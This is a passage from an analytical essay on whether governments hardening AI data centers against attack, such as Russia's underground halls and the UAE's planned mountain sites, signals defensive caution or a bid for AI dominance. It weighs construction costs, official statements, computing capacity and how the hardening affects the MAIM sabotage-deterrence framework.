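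A late start can mislead in the other direction. A government that already wanted to put its AI projects out of rivals' reach could use an attack as an excuse, and its schedule would look the same as that of a government acting only out of fear.

### What strength can add

Protection far beyond the known threat needs another explanation, so the deep halls in the table have a higher ratio than hardening in general. How much higher depends partly on the cost of building underground, which experts disagree about. A consultant quoted by ServerNews thinks it would cost 30 to 40 percent more than building on the surface, while an analyst quoted by Trapnell thinks a data center in a former mine could cost two to five times as much.

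Epoch AI estimates that an AI site costs $38 billion per gigawatt, including $12 billion for construction. On those figures, protection that adds 30 to 40 percent to the construction cost would raise the total by only about 9 to 13 percent, which a nervous but otherwise ordinary owner might pay. Protection that makes construction cost two to five times as much would raise the total by 32 to 126 percent. That expense would be hard to explain as protection against drones, particularly if concrete shelters were available for much less.

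The contents of the strongest halls may be a better clue to the intended attacker than the halls' strength. Russia categorizes sites by how much the government would suffer without them, not by how many AI chips they hold. UAE officials are considering mountain halls for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Both plans seem meant more to keep a state running than to win an AI race, though a secret government AI project could qualify for the same protection.

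Russia is also unlikely to become dominant. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. In July the Kremlin's spokesman said that the country "cannot compete" with the leading American language models. He had no obvious reason to understate Russia's position, but we can't infer from its weakness today what its government hopes to do later.

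### What public explanations can add

Russian officials have been open about their reason. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that data centers "need to dig in" and that he would rather move them underground than abroad. A Rostelecom deputy president, Valery Yermakov, had already linked backup centers to a change in the threats the company faces. These statements fit the timing and the measures, but they are easy to make, and a government seeking dominance would give the same explanation.

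Silence is just as hard to interpret. In June, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that technology experts considered the country's plans unaffected. According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, Emirati officials had begun their review soon after Iran's attacks started. The experts may not have known, and a country that promotes itself as a safe place to invest has good reason not to publicize a plan for bunkers. So a gap between public statements and private plans is poor evidence of aggressive intent.

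An explanation is most useful when an observer can test it. If a government says that a bunker is for backup copies of state records, the site should need only modest power and cooling. Hundreds of megawatts of cooling equipment outside the tunnel would show that the explanation was false or incomplete, but not whether the chips were training a model meant to dominate rivals or answering customers' questions.

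### Why a rival may object anyway

Hardening a data center can hurt a rival that relies on the threat of sabotage, even if the owner's motive is defensive. Suppose the rival thinks an attack would have an 80 percent chance of stopping a project today, but only a 30 percent chance once the project has moved into a mountain. The move weakens the rival's threat by more than half, whether the owner moved because of Iranian drones or because of a plan to control superintelligence.

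Whether this matters depends on who is making the threat. Nets, jammers and fragment walls could hinder a regional enemy while leaving a major power with most of its options. MAIM is mainly about major powers, so this kind of protection should hardly disturb it. Deep halls and wide dispersal would disturb it much more, because they also hinder the strongest attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against hardening that looks like a drastic escalation therefore applies more to a new hall inside a mountain than to a steel cage over chillers.

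The amount of computing matters too. The UAE campus would have more than 40 times the combined capacity of the three Yandex sites. Burying Russia's government databases would have very little effect on the balance between the leading AI powers, but burying several gigawatts of advanced chips might affect it greatly, even if every official involved was concerned only about Iran.

A Chinese analyst might see the UAE campus as an American project rather than an Emirati one, because OpenAI and Oracle are among its partners and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American technology. Protecting the campus against Iran would also protect computing that American companies could use. A Chinese official could therefore honestly count the measures as an American advantage, even if an Emirati official was honest in calling them defensive.

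Intentions can also change during a building's working life, which ServerNews puts at 15 to 20 years for an underground data center. A hall that Rostelecom digs for government records during this war could hold AI chips under a different government in 2040, if it had enough power and cooling.
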